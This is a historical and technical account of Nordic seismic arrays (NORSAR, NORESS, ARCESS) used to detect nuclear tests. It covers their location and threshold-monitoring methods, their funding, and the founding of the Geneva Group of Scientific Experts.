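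NOA was so wide that small errors in direction spoiled the beam, which made the array good at measuring direction. But its width also meant that signals often matched poorly across the array, especially at high frequencies. At first NOA could not use frequencies above 4.5 hertz, and analysts mostly worked between 1.2 and 3.2 hertz. That was reasonable for teleseismic events, whose higher frequencies largely fade before they reach the array.

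In 1976 the United States cut the array to seven subarrays, and NORSAR was free to experiment with the equipment. One of its first changes was to let some sensors record up to 8 hertz. This proved useful on 14 September 1979, when an earthquake of magnitude 5.8 in Kamchatka, in the far east of the Soviet Union, filled the record in the usual band. When NORSAR's seismologists filtered the record to keep only 3.2 to 5.2 hertz, they saw a clear signal, a minute after the earthquake's, from an explosion of less than a kiloton in Kazakhstan.

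Ringdal and colleagues take the record as proof that a state could not safely hide a test behind a nearby earthquake. This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the recorded earthquake was in Kamchatka, thousands of kilometres from the Kazakh test site. Waves from an earthquake close to the site would travel almost the same path as those from the explosion and keep about as much of their high frequencies, so a filter would separate the two less easily.

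The small array NORESS came out of a change in the test-ban talks. Between 1977 and 1980, American, British and Soviet negotiators discussed placing seismic stations inside each other's countries, where they would record explosions at regional distances with the high frequencies still present. High-frequency waves have short wavelengths. At 5 hertz, a wave that crosses the ground at 8 km per second has a wavelength of only 1.6 km, so recordings of it from sensors tens of kilometres apart cannot usefully be added together.

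In 1979 NORSAR placed six sensors inside one of NOA's subarrays, 125 metres to about 2 km apart. It chose irregular spacing to measure how quickly signals and noise stop matching as the distance between sensors grows. The final version of 1984 had one sensor at the centre and rings of three, five, seven and nine around it. Mykkeltveit (1983) describes a planned version in which the innermost ring had a radius of 200 metres and each ring's radius was 2.25 times that of the ring inside it. This gave many different spacings, so analysts could choose the sensors to suit the wave. They would leave out the outer ring for frequencies of 3 hertz and above, and the two inner rings for low frequencies.

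### Why Scandinavia was a good place to listen

Most of Sweden, Finland and eastern Norway lies on a shield, a very old part of a continent with hard rock near the surface. Hard, unbroken rock absorbs less seismic energy than young or fractured rock. The advantage is greatest for a wave called Lg, which consists mostly of S-wave energy trapped in the Earth's crust. Loughran (1985) reports that across the shield, Lg carries well to about 20 degrees, or 2,200 km, at 1 hertz and to about half that distance at 4 hertz. Lg is often the easiest wave to see from weak events in the region.

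The distances to the Soviet test sites were useful too. Novaya Zemlya is about 1,100 km from the northern tip of Norway's array network and 2,300 km from NORESS, close enough for regional methods. The site in Kazakhstan is about 4,000 km from southern Norway. At that distance, the P wave has travelled below the complex structure of the crust and upper mantle and usually arrives as a clean pulse.

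NORSAR was also lucky in its geology. The rock under one NOA subarray, labelled 06C, focuses P waves from Kazakhstan, making them stronger there than anywhere else in the array. This was the main reason the seismologists put NORESS there. Loughran (1990), in one of NORSAR's half-yearly reports, gives NORESS a 90 per cent chance of detecting an explosion as small as 0.1 kilotons at the Kazakh site, if noise was normal and the explosion was not decoupled. An array of the same design elsewhere, or the same array monitoring another test site, might do considerably worse.

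Geography could also make it harder to tell earthquakes from explosions. In October 2010 an earthquake of mb 4.7 struck northern Novaya Zemlya. The array in northern Norway recorded both P and S waves, but Hellesen and colleagues found a clear P wave and hardly any S wave at Hagfors. They found the same pattern in paper records of aftershocks from a four-megaton Soviet test in 1973. An analyst who had only the Swedish records and applied the P/S test without correcting for the path could have mistaken the 2010 earthquake for an explosion.

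### Locating an event from one site

Before NORESS, seismologists normally needed several stations around an event to locate it. A small array measures direction by itself, and the gap between two kinds of wave gives the distance. Ringdal and Mykkeltveit (1980), in *An Experimental Small Subarray within the NORSAR Array*, combined the two in a four-step procedure:

1. Measure the speed at which each wave sweeps across the array, and use it to tell P waves from Lg waves.
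2. Read the time at which each of them begins.
3. Take the direction of the event from the beam.
4. Calculate the distance from the gap between P and Lg, using a simple model of the crust.

They assumed that Lg travels at 3.5 km per second and that P waves travel at just over 8 km per second below the crust. For a shallow event 500 km away, their model gives a gap of about 74 seconds between the two arrivals. Each further kilometre adds 0.16 seconds, so a one-second error in the gap changes the estimated distance by about 6 km.

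They tried the procedure with the first six sensors on 16 events in the Nordic region, 200 to 1,200 km away and with magnitudes from 2.0 to 3.5. For 15 of these they had an independent location from the ordinary Nordic stations. Their results differed from these locations by a median of 11 km in distance, 3 degrees in direction and 30 km in location. Most of the location error came from the direction, since 3 degrees is about 26 km sideways at a distance of 500 km. When they took the direction from the Lg wave instead of the largest P wave, the median difference in direction doubled to 6 degrees and the location error rose to 45 km.

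The Nordic network's own event locations were uncertain by 10 to 30 km or more, so a site 2 km wide did about as well as stations spread over several countries. But the sample was very small, and the researchers picked the arrival times by hand. They also found it hard to tell S waves from Lg waves by speed alone. About five years later, a minicomputer ran the whole procedure automatically on data from the finished 25-sensor array, which made the method practical for daily monitoring.

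### Combining the arrays

Other arrays soon followed the NORESS pattern. Finland completed one at Sysmä, in the south of the country, in 1985, according to the University of Helsinki's *Nuclear test monitoring*. The array, first called FINESA and later FINESS, had 16 sites and was about half as wide as NORESS (Ringdal, 1996). In 1987 NORSAR built ARCESS near Karasjok in northern Norway with the same layout as NORESS, and hid the vaults under turf and moss because reindeer herds crossed the site. GERESS, in south-eastern Germany, had the same number of sensors over a slightly larger area. Even smaller arrays, with nine sites each, were built on Spitsbergen and at Apatity in north-western Russia in the early 1990s.

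Several arrays can locate an event better than one, but first someone has to work out which of their detections come from the same event. In an hour each array may pick up many waves from mines, distant earthquakes and local noise. Programs of the 1980s usually began with a trial location based on a few detections and then searched through combinations of the others. Ringdal and his colleague Tormod Kværna instead started from a fixed grid of places where an event might have happened. *A Multichannel Processing Approach to Real Time Network Detection* (Ringdal and Kvaerna, 1989) introduced this method, called generalized beamforming. For each grid point, the computer looks for detections that match the times and directions at which waves from there should reach each array.

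The P wave from an explosion on Novaya Zemlya should reach ARCESS in 148 seconds, FINESA in 228 and NORESS in 284, and the S wave should reach ARCESS in 257. If ARCESS detects a P wave from the right direction, the computer checks for a P wave at FINESA 80 seconds later, an S wave at ARCESS after 109 seconds and a P wave at NORESS after 136. If it finds enough of these, it declares an event and repeats the search on a finer grid around that point. The method works like an ordinary beam, but with arrays in place of single sensors and lists of detections in place of raw records.

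In *A performance test of the generalized beamforming method*, Kvaerna (1989) compared the method with Assess, the expert system then in use, on 77 events recorded by NORESS and ARCESS. Generalized beamforming found 73 of the events and Assess found 74. Generalized beamforming produced 8 false events, each of which an analyst has to check and reject, while Assess produced 15. It also correctly labeled 143 of 194 waves, compared with 132 for Assess, though in 41 cases it chose a later signal instead of the true arrival. Three simple rules raised the number of correct labels to 165.

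Of the 39 events that both arrays had detected, Assess placed eight within 10 km of the analyst's solution, against three for the other method, but it was off by more than 200 km in five cases, against two. The comparison probably favoured Assess a little, because the analyst had produced the reference solutions by correcting those of Assess.

By 1990 NORSAR was running generalized beamforming on four arrays. Kvaerna (1992), in *Initial results from global Generalized Beamforming*, then tried the method on data from about 60 stations around the world. An extended version became the automatic processing method in GSETT-3, the last of the worldwide trials.

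### The largest explosion that could have gone unseen

Ringdal and Kværna used threshold monitoring to estimate how large an explosion at a given place and time could have been without standing out from the noise. The usual measure of a monitoring network is the smallest event it should detect, averaged over normal conditions. That average doesn't show what the network could miss at a particular moment, such as the minutes after a large earthquake, when a state might hope to test unnoticed. Threshold monitoring resembles Ringdal's earlier use of stations that had recorded nothing, but it applies to every moment, whether or not anyone has detected an event.

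Ringdal and Kvaerna (1992), in *Continuous Seismic Threshold Monitoring*, set out the calculation. The computer steers each array towards the test site. For every moment t, it measures the signal level Sᵢ(t) at the time when a wave that left the site at t would arrive, and converts it into a magnitude:

aᵢ(t) = log Sᵢ(t) + bᵢ

The correction bᵢ comes from earlier explosions of known magnitude at the same site. With σ again as the scatter of station magnitudes, an explosion of magnitude m would have produced a signal above the observed level at one or more arrays with probability

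g(m, t) = 1 − ∏ [1 − Φ((m − aᵢ(t))/σ)]

where Φ is again the share of the bell curve to the left of a given point. The threshold is the magnitude at which g reaches 0.90.

If σ is 0.3 and the noise at a single array corresponds to magnitude 2.5, the threshold is about 2.9. With three equally quiet arrays, it falls to about 2.5. If a mine blast near one of them raises the noise there to 4.0, the network's threshold rises only to about 2.6, because the other two would still have recorded a larger explosion. A large distant earthquake causes more serious interference because its waves reach all the arrays.

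Kvaerna and Ringdal tested the method on Novaya Zemlya for a week, using NORESS, ARCESS and FINESA. The week began on 24 October 1990, the day the Soviet Union fired its last nuclear test, with an mb of 5.7. The threshold jumped to 5.64 at the time of the explosion. Later that day two earthquakes of mb 5.2 and 5.4 in Xinjiang, in western China, raised it to about 3.0. The next day an earthquake of mb 6.0 in the Hindu Kush raised it to 3.8, the highest peak of the week apart from the explosion.

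The threshold was at or below 2.5 for more than 99 per cent of the week. It rose above that level 34 times, for a total of 43 minutes, and the researchers could match every peak to an event that other networks had located. An analyst watching the site would have had about five short intervals a day to examine. The researchers report that on many other days no significant peak appears.

A limit of 2.5 is low enough that even a fully decoupled one-kiloton explosion in hard rock, at about mb 2.6, would probably have risen above the noise at one of the arrays. But small mining blasts also produce signals of that size, and threshold monitoring does not show what caused a peak.

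The calibration is a weakness because only large explosions on Novaya Zemlya were available, and small ones produce relatively more high-frequency energy. Ringdal and Kvaerna tried to allow for this with wider filters but called the effect uncertain. NORSAR later scaled down its recordings of the October 1990 test to mb 2.6 and added them to real noise. Kvaerna and Ringdal (1993) report that this confirmed the network's capability. It was a useful check on the noise, but the scaled-down signal still had the frequency content of a large explosion.

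Where a site has had no earlier explosions, analysts must estimate bᵢ from a general model of how waves weaken with distance. Ringdal and Kvaerna mapped the whole Nordic region in this way. The magnitude threshold was below 0.5 within about 300 km of an array and between 2.0 and 2.5 in parts of the Norwegian and Barents Seas. It rose by about one unit during a large distant earthquake. NORSAR also applied threshold monitoring to India's nuclear tests of May 1998.

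### A detection in 1988 and a miss in 1979

On 28 December 1988 the Soviet Union fired a nuclear device of about 0.2 kilotons in Kazakhstan. NORESS measured its body-wave magnitude (mb) as 4.1, and the signal on its beam was nearly 15 times as strong as the noise. If the beam had the full gain of five, the ratio at a typical single sensor was only about three. Ringdal and colleagues knew of only two stations outside the Soviet Union, NOA and NORESS, that detected and reported the test automatically. They added that NORESS would have detected even a much smaller explosion.

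The explosion took place at a known test site, along the path for which NORESS was best placed, and the Soviet government announced it. Detecting it from 4,000 km away was still remarkable.

Nine years earlier NOA had recorded an explosion that nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about. On 16 September 1979, two days after the Kamchatka earthquake, Soviet engineers set off a nuclear charge of a third of a kiloton beside a coal mine at Yunokommunarsk in Ukraine, to see whether it would clear the mine of methane. They disguised the operation as a civil defence drill and evacuated the town's 8,000 residents. The Moscow newspaper *Izvestiya* revealed the explosion in June 1992.

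Ringdal and Richards (1992), in *The Ukrainian event of 16 September 1979*, then searched the old records. They found no such event in the worldwide earthquake lists or NORSAR's monthly bulletin, but the unedited output of NOA's automatic detector included one of mb 3.3, seven seconds before noon Moscow time. The computer had placed it near Crimea, almost 500 km from the mine. When they recalculated the time for the mine's true position, they got 08:59:57 or 09:00:00 Greenwich time, depending on the travel-time tables. Soviet engineers usually fired their civilian nuclear explosions exactly on the hour.

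The analyst in 1979 had seen the event but left it out of the bulletin. The signal appeared on at least four subarrays but matched poorly across the array, so the location was unreliable. Leaving it out was sensible, since the bulletin was meant to list well-recorded events. NORSAR also lacked the storage to keep all its data and later reused the tape, leaving only a paper plot and a list entry. Of the 124 Soviet civilian nuclear explosions, this is apparently the only one that the outside world missed.

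Ringdal and Richards concluded that stations should keep and report every automatic detection, even those an analyst distrusts, as the Group of Scientific Experts in Geneva had repeatedly urged. A weak signal may mean nothing on its own, but it can confirm a later report from a newspaper, satellite or informant that gives a place and time.

They thought the arrays of 1992 would very probably have detected and located the blast, but they were less sure that anyone would have recognised it as an explosion, because events of this size were often hard to identify even with regional records. Thirty years later Ringdal and colleagues wrote more confidently that the present network would have flagged it as suspicious and that it would then have needed further investigation.

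## Who built and paid for the national programmes

A university could run a few seismometers on its own budget, but a large array needed a richer sponsor that wanted the data. When the United States offered to build one in Norway in the late 1960s, seismologists at the University of Bergen supported the plan but lacked the resources to take it on themselves. The sponsor in Norway was mainly the Pentagon, while in Sweden it was the government, through a defence research institute and a foreign ministry committed to disarmament. Finland's foreign ministry paid a university institute for its research, and Britain built arrays in Canada, Australia and India.

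### Sweden's bomb research

FOA had studied nuclear weapons for more than twenty years before Sweden had a seismic array. Eleven days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the Supreme Commander of the Swedish forces asked FOA for a report on the new weapon. In *Sweden and the Bomb*, a history based on declassified files, Jonter (2001) counts five main studies between 1948 and 1965 of what Sweden would need to build a nuclear weapon, and concludes that the country could have begun concrete preparations by 1955.

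In 1958 the Swedish parliament put off a decision on the bomb and limited FOA to "protection research" on how to defend the country against nuclear attack. The limit was hard to enforce because much of the knowledge needed for defence is also useful for building weapons. Jonter thinks FOA overstepped the limit at least a couple of times, whereas an earlier government investigator, Olof Forssberg, found that it never did. In 1962 a group working for the Supreme Commander was still planning for a hundred tactical nuclear weapons, and in 1965 the military put their cost at 1,950 million Swedish kronor. The next year the government refused to fund the preparations. In 1968 Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them.

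The weapons research and the detection work overlapped for a few years. FOA's annual report for 1965/66 records that its staff summarised how nuclear devices work and advised the Swedish disarmament delegation in Geneva. In April 1966 two FOA scientists, Ola Dahlman and Ulf Ericsson, joined a Nordic committee on detecting underground tests.

Sweden's effort to keep a bomb possible did not necessarily conflict with its work on verifying a test ban. The group of 1962 had advised Sweden to destroy its plants if states agreed to ban nuclear weapons, and to arm itself if they could not agree. That advice gave the government good reason to find out whether such agreements could be policed. This is a plausible motive for its verification work, but it is undocumented.

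There is less sign that money or staff moved from weapons research to seismology. Nuclear weapons work fell from 26.5 per cent of FOA's research in 1965/66 to 20 per cent in 1967/68, while Sweden was planning the seismic array at Hagfors, but Jonter describes a deliberate policy, from 1968, of moving people and equipment from weapons work to materials research. In 1970 the department of nuclear chemistry became a department of materials research.

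A link between the bomb research and the detection work is easier to imagine in the measurement of radioactivity. FOA gave priority to instruments for measuring it in the early 1950s, and in 2001 a Swedish-designed detector for radioactive xenon, called SAUNA, went into service at the treaty's station on Spitsbergen. But these events are fifty years apart, and it is only a guess that one led to the other. The bomb research probably helped the detection work mostly by giving Sweden an institute whose physicists understood nuclear explosions and whose advice the government was used to seeking.

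### The common Nordic station

In August 1965 the foreign ministers of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden agreed to study whether their countries could jointly help detect underground tests. In January 1966 Alva Myrdal, a Swedish diplomat and disarmament campaigner, chaired a meeting in Stockholm that set up a committee of scientists.

The committee reported in March 1967. It thought a large array would work best in southern Finland, southern Norway or the border area between southern Norway and Sweden, and that several smaller arrays, perhaps including one in Greenland, would also help. It estimated the costs but considered it "outside its competence to propose a definite financing arrangement". Dahlman later told Ringdal and colleagues that the idea had been, at least at first, to share one station, but that the discussion never got as far as who would own or staff it.

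On 20 June 1967 the Norwegian newspaper *Aftenposten* revealed that the United States had offered to build a huge array in Norway. The next day John Lyng, the foreign minister, assured a parliamentary committee that it would not hinder the Nordic plan and would be an excellent supplement to a Nordic network. A second Nordic committee, which included government officials, met for the first time a few days later. Sweden put forward its own plan for Hagfors at about the same time. The new committee dropped the plan for a common station and turned to scientific cooperation. Dahlman, who came from one of the two countries getting an array, remembers no disappointment among the members from the others.

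The second committee reported in August 1969, and its most lasting proposal was an annual seminar. The first was held in Oslo that November and the fiftieth in Uppsala in October 2019, although participants have talked less about test-ban verification in the last decade or two. The Nordic countries never created the data centre that the committee had recommended, or the joint research group that Norway had offered to host. The committee also recommended a sensitive station in northern Scandinavia, but none was built until 1987, when NORSAR completed the American-funded ARCESS array.

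In January 1973 Nordic experts also agreed on a joint research programme, and each country estimated how many months of work it could contribute, but they never carried out the programme as a coordinated effort. By then much of the research depended on data from the Norwegian array. At that year's seminar in Helsinki, NORSAR's staff gave twelve talks based on this data, and four speakers from elsewhere also used it.

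### Norway's agreement with the United States

The University of Bergen had worked with the Americans on small seismic stations since the early 1960s. Norwegian military intelligence had also discussed stations with them, but nothing came of those talks. The large array was arranged more publicly. The Norwegian parliament approved the plan unanimously and without debate, and two weeks later, on 15 June 1968, the two governments signed an agreement to build it. Even the Socialist People's Party, usually more reluctant to cooperate with the United States, welcomed it. Norway had suffered fallout from the Soviet tests on Novaya Zemlya, and the Americans were offering to pay for the array.

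The agreement allowed open sharing of the array's data. From 30 June 1971, either government could end the agreement by giving a year's notice.

The Norwegians took the openness seriously and put the data centre at Kjeller, near Oslo, outside the fence of the defence research establishment FFI. FFI's director, Finn Lied, had wanted his institute to develop the data processing, but after FFI built the array, a civilian research council took over and set up NORSAR to run it. Ivan Passechnik, who later became the main Soviet spokesman in the Geneva expert group, spoke at NORSAR's first international seminar, in November 1971. Scientists from a Moscow institute visited often in the following years.

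ARPA and the US Air Force paid FFI 41 million Norwegian kroner (about 400 million today) to build the array. Most of it went on roads, trenches, cables and vaults. The United States supplied the seismometers and computers separately, and about 100 IBM employees in Washington worked on the software. The array was still cheap compared with nuclear weapons. Sweden's planners had estimated that the hundred bombs they had planned would cost nearly fifty times as many Swedish kronor as FFI received in Norwegian kroner, and the two currencies had roughly similar values.

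NORSAR began with a scientific staff of four, besides its computer operators and technicians. The United States paid nearly all its costs:

| Two years from | United States, million kroner | Norwegian research council, million kroner |
|---|---|---|
| July 1970 | 8.3 | 0.22 |
| July 1972 | 10.8 | 0.2 |
| July 1974 | 12.1 | 0.71 |

Norway's share over the six years was about 3.5 per cent. In June 1973 the American connection also made NORSAR the first site outside the United States on ARPANET, the computer network that later developed into the internet.

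### Two American proposals to cut the array

In December 1970, before NORSAR had begun to process the array's data regularly, ARPA announced that it would have met most of its research goals by mid-1972. It set out six options for the array after that, from full operation to permanent closure, and said it would no longer cover all the running costs. NORSAR's advisory board wanted to keep the array fully working, which would cost 3.4 million kroner a year, about thirty times what the research council was contributing. The council's director replied that he had no mandate to discuss sharing the costs.

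In April 1972 ARPA changed its mind because a complete test ban looked more likely again. Norway had argued for the array but had not offered to pay for it, so the array's survival depended mostly on how likely American officials thought a treaty was.

Ringdal and colleagues argue that the threat of closure proves that the United States had no secret plan to use the array for spying beyond its stated purpose of detecting Soviet explosions. The threat is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because ARPA was a research agency and other American bodies also used the data, including the Air Force Technical Applications Center (AFTAC), which monitors foreign nuclear tests for the US government.

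The second proposal came from Carl Romney, the seismologist whose overestimate of the number of doubtful earthquakes had damaged the Geneva plan in 1959. By 1976 he ran nuclear monitoring research at ARPA, which now preferred a worldwide network of single stations to large arrays. On 1 April he proposed to cut NOA from 22 subarrays with short-period seismometers to three, and to leave it unstaffed at night and at weekends.

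NORSAR accepted that some reduction was unavoidable but wanted to improve on Romney's plan, which kept long-period instruments at seven subarrays. In May a Norwegian delegation flew to Washington and argued that all seven could also keep their short-period instruments at very little extra cost. The Americans agreed. AFTAC took over the running costs, and ARPA paid for a joint research programme. Since AFTAC needed only three of the subarrays for its own monitoring, the other four were available for the experiments that led to NORESS.

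American funding for NORESS more than replaced the money lost in the cut. ARPA gave about six million kroner a year for the array from 1984 to 1987. In 1992 ARPA provided another three million kroner for the first year of the array at Apatity in Russia.

### The move to Norwegian money

In November 1993 the US Congress decided that ARPA should stop developing and running experimental arrays because the technology was now mature. NORSAR's success had helped bring this about. In March 1995 ARPA proposed to hand NORESS, ARCESS and the array on Spitsbergen over to Norway, along with their running costs, over two years from that October. The handover did not include the large array, NOA, which the US Air Force continued to pay for. Norway's recent contribution of 600,000 dollars to modernising NOA, about a third of the cost, had helped persuade the Americans to pay the rest.

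Until then the Norwegian foreign ministry had paid only for NORSAR's work in the Geneva expert group. The ministry refused NORSAR's request for ten million kroner a year. NORSAR then applied successfully to a programme for nuclear safety in the far north, which dealt mainly with unsafe reactors and radioactive waste in north-west Russia. Including the money for the Geneva work, the ministry's support rose from 2.1 million kroner in 1995 to 8.2 million in 1998.

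Norway made a more permanent arrangement when it ratified the test-ban treaty in 1999. Parliament made NORSAR the national data centre, to run the treaty's stations in Norway and advise the government on suspicious events. Parliament granted 15.3 million kroner for the first year. According to Ringdal and colleagues, this ended the dependence on American money for running the arrays. Seismologists in several other countries told them that their own governments had ratified the treaty without assigning the work to any institution, and that funding had been hard to get.

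The Norwegian government soon cut its grant too, to 13.3 million kroner in 2000. NORSAR lobbied members of parliament for years, but after 15 years the grant was worth about half as much as in 1999. Anne Strømmen Lycke, who became head of NORSAR in 2014, documented the shortfall and drew up a revised programme of work. The grant began to recover in 2017, and by 2021 it was back to about its original value. By then NORSAR had three more treaty stations to run and had to keep staff on call around the clock. The ministry also paid extra between 2017 and 2021 for new software to detect and analyse events.

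The CTBTO, the treaty organisation in Vienna, now also pays 61 per cent of the running costs of NOA and 69 per cent of those of ARCESS. It negotiated this arrangement with Norway after 2003.

### Finland and the British-built arrays

Finland added test-ban research to an existing university institute. According to *Seismology in Finland in the Twentieth Century* (Luosto and Hyvönen, 2001), the Finnish Senate rejected a proposal for seismic stations in 1911, and the country's first station opened in Helsinki in 1924 with instruments donated by a scientific society. In the 1950s young physicists at the University of Helsinki built recorders sensitive enough to detect small local earthquakes. The huge Soviet explosions on Novaya Zemlya gave seismology new importance, and in 1961 the university founded its Institute of Seismology.

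The Finnish foreign ministry has funded research on test-ban verification at the institute since 1976, when the Geneva expert group first met. Around 2000 the institute had 11 academic and 15 technical posts, but its staff also studied local earthquakes and the structure of the Earth's crust. In the 1970s the builders of planned nuclear power stations had also needed its work to estimate earthquake risk. The institute would therefore have existed without a test ban, which made it less vulnerable than NORSAR to a change of policy abroad. The two institutions worked together on the Finnish array.

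Britain had an array programme separate from the American one and built medium-sized arrays at home and in Canada, Australia and India. The Canadian station at Yellowknife, in the Northwest Territories, and NOA were two of the first three stations that the CTBTO certified for the treaty's network, in July 2000. The organisation said at the time that both could detect events below magnitude 4 up to 10,000 km away.

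The builder of an array may have little control over what the host country later does. India, for example, exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and in 1996 it refused to let the treaty list any monitoring station on its territory.

### Whether NORSAR was independent

For its first 25 years, NORSAR could not have survived in anything like its actual form without the United States. Its staff could improve the terms of an American funding cut, as they did in 1976, but they could not prevent one. Without American money, Norway would probably have had a share in a Nordic station or a small array like Sweden's three-station array at Hagfors, which gives an idea of what a small state might build for itself at the time.

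Norwegian scientists had much more control over the analysis. They ran the array, chose many of the research problems and published what they found. After the first threat of closure, the chief seismologist, Eystein Husebye, and his colleagues drew up their own research programme, and the Norwegian research council agreed to fund it. Norway's small contribution may have mattered more than its share of the budget suggests, because it paid for work the Americans had not ordered.

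Open data also made the source of the money less important. A seismologist who suspected NORSAR of slanting its results to please Washington could ask for the records and repeat the analysis. This access protected the credibility of NORSAR's findings, but it did not protect the array itself.

Even after 1999 NORSAR was not fully independent. Parliament's grant covered the stations and advice to the government, but not advanced research on detection. NORSAR competed for US defence and energy department contracts to fund that research, and these typically paid for one or two full-time researchers a year. When NORSAR re-equipped the ARCESS array in 2014 to 2016, the data still went directly to AFTAC as well as to Kjeller and Vienna. NORSAR also depended on Russia for data from Apatity, which stopped arriving in September 2020 after Russia banned sending such records abroad.

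Norwegian funding was not clearly safer than American funding. The United States twice proposed drastic cuts but paid for most of NORSAR's work for a quarter of a century. Norwegian governments let their grant to NORSAR lose half its value in 15 years, during which North Korea carried out its first three nuclear tests.

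## How Sweden's proposal became a standing group of experts

No country could monitor the whole world from its own territory, however good its stations were. In 1965 Sweden proposed that countries pool their seismic data, and in 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE) to work out how. The group met for twenty years under Swedish chairmen, with a Norwegian as its scientific secretary.

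### The detection club

The eight non-aligned members of the Geneva committee had at first wanted to give scientists a much larger role. Their 1962 memorandum proposed an international commission of a few highly qualified scientists, possibly from non-aligned countries. According to Schmalberger, the commission would have processed data on explosions and reported suspicious events, and a party to the treaty could have invited it to inspect the site. In February 1963 the Soviet Union included such a commission in its offer of two or three inspections a year. The Partial Test Ban Treaty had no verification provisions, so the commission was never set up.

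On 2 September 1965 the Swedish delegation, led by Alva Myrdal, submitted a memorandum proposing a more modest plan, which its scientific advisers called a "detection club". The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament (1965) attached the memorandum to its report to the United Nations. The club would be "an international data service, giving access to first class data for independent analysis". Members would share their stations' recordings and draw their own conclusions. The Swedes deliberately left out identification and inspection, which had divided the nuclear powers since 1959.

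By 1965, the memorandum says, a good station could detect an explosion of about one kiloton from up to 10,000 km away, a range that covers half the globe. No country was large enough to contain such a signal, so other countries could detect a test without help from the state that carried it out. According to a British paper attached to the same report, the network planned in 1958 relied on stations within about 1,000 km of an explosion, but British scientists had since turned to waves from much farther away, which arrive in a simpler form.

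Under the Swedish proposal, members would continuously circulate short bulletins like those that seismologists already exchanged about earthquakes, and would send copies of their records on request. The bulletins could travel over the network that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) used for weather data. Sweden thought selected stations in a fairly small number of countries would be enough, though the volume of data might require an international coordinating body. It proposed keeping some stations outside the club, so that a state planning a secret test could not be sure how small a signal the others could detect. Sweden promised to build up its own resources and share the data, and expected the same in return. The array at Hagfors began operating four years later.

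In 1966 Sweden also proposed a way to use such data. A country that had recorded a suspicious event would present its evidence and ask the suspected country for an explanation. If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the challenging country could demand an inspection. If the suspected country kept refusing, the challenger could leave the treaty and take its evidence to the UN Security Council. Every member had the same right to challenge another, but a country without good seismic data would have had little evidence to present.

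### The Soviet conditions of 1966

The Swedish foreign ministry invited scientists to Stockholm in May 1966 to discuss the club. It expected them to come from Japan, India, Australia, Canada and possibly Italy, according to *Swedish Disarmament Bid* (1966), in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. The ministry hoped they could find a system good enough to make inspections unnecessary. Sweden also approached Poland and planned to invite Romania and Egypt.

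Poland asked Moscow for advice. On 26 April the Politburo, the highest body of the Soviet Communist Party, sent secret instructions to Alexei Roshchin, its representative in Geneva (CPSU CC Politburo, 1966). He was to say that the club deserved attention if it could lead to a treaty banning underground tests. But its members should supply data only as a matter of good will, and should not have to accept inspections or monitoring on their territory. Each state, rather than an international body, should evaluate the data. The Politburo also favoured Polish attendance at the Stockholm meeting, mainly to find out more about the plan (*Extract from Decisions of the Politburo of the CPSU CC*, 1966).

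Sweden had to concede little to meet these conditions. Its memorandum already left the analysis to each state and did not include inspections, and Roshchin was to tell the Swedes that Moscow had noticed their reliance on national means of detection. The link to a treaty was harder to meet, because the United States and Britain still insisted on inspections. Both superpowers said they were prepared to take part in an exchange of seismic data, but Sweden was still proposing one in 1969.

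### From occasional meetings to a formal proposal

In 1968 the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) organised a study by seismologists from ten countries, four of them nuclear powers, and published it the next year. According to *The GSE Story* (Console 2025), the seismologists concluded that explosions of ten kilotons or more were easy to detect anywhere, and those of one to ten kilotons in most regions. Smaller explosions were difficult to detect, especially if the testing state decoupled them. The seismologists thought that a worldwide network would need about 50 to 100 high-quality stations, compared with the 180 manned posts of the Geneva plan.

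In 1970 Canada used information about stations in 33 countries to estimate what the stations could detect together. Two years later Canada and Sweden produced a joint paper on an experiment to distinguish shallow earthquakes from explosions. So by the early 1970s two countries without nuclear weapons were already doing on a small scale what the detection club was meant to do.

In July 1973 the Geneva conference, by then called the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, held a meeting of experts. Sweden, the United States, Canada, Japan and Italy submitted papers. Norway, which was not a member, sent one by letter. Console, an Italian seismologist who was there, credits two young researchers at FOA, Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson, with seeing that occasional meetings would never produce anything concrete. They wanted a group that would keep working together, with a consistent agenda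 and a clear mandate from governments.

Sweden turned this into a proposal almost three years later. On 26 March 1976 it submitted a working paper, CCD/482, with an example of a possible network. Experts met again in April, and on the 22nd the Swedish delegate, Gustaf Hamilton, formally asked the conference to set up a group. Sweden's draft terms of reference, later numbered CCD/495, appear in the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Fourth Meeting* (1976). The experts were to specify:

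- a global network made up of existing and planned stations;
- the data that the stations should supply;
- the means of sending these data quickly to data centres;
- the equipment and procedures that the centres would need to detect, locate and identify events.

They would also try to estimate how small an event the system could detect and identify, but they were not to say whether this was good enough to verify a test ban. Governments would decide that, and a state could join the study without accepting that any system was adequate. Hamilton described the group's responsibility as "purely scientific".

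### Why governments could agree to it

This restriction meant that governments could join the group whether or not they thought a test ban could be verified. Mark Allen, the British delegate, told the same meeting that an explosion of up to 50 kilotons might in some circumstances produce a signal too weak to identify, and that it was "quite impossible" to verify a test ban adequately by national seismic means. He nevertheless welcomed the Swedish proposal, because cooperation could improve the identification of larger events.

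Canada and the Netherlands also supported the proposal. Canada wanted the group to include experts from outside the conference whose countries had extensive seismological resources. This suited Norway, whose latest paper Allen had singled out for praise.

On 20 July 1976 Akporode Clark, the Nigerian delegate to the Conference of the Committee on Disarmament, complained of a tendency to turn the conference into "a forum for endless scientific studies" unconnected with any draft treaty (*Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirteenth Meeting*, 1976). Clark was reviewing the conference's work in general, but its chairman made a statement on setting up the seismic group at the same meeting. Nigeria had been one of the eight countries behind the memorandum of 1962.

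The conference created the group two days later. According to Console, the experts' final mandate also included considering the financial implications of the data centres. Governments appointed the experts, as Husebye and Ringdal (1978) point out, so the group was never a purely academic body.

### How the group worked

The GSE first met on 2 August 1976. It chose Ulf Ericsson of FOA as chairman and Frode Ringdal of NORSAR as scientific secretary. Console lists experts from sixteen countries at this session. Romania was the only member of the Soviet alliance among them, so the Soviet Union seems to have played no part in choosing the two officers. Experts from the Soviet Union and its other allies came to later sessions and worked with both men. Ericsson remained chairman until his death in November 1982. In February 1983 the group unanimously elected Dahlman to succeed him. Ringdal stayed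 as secretary for all of the group's twenty years.

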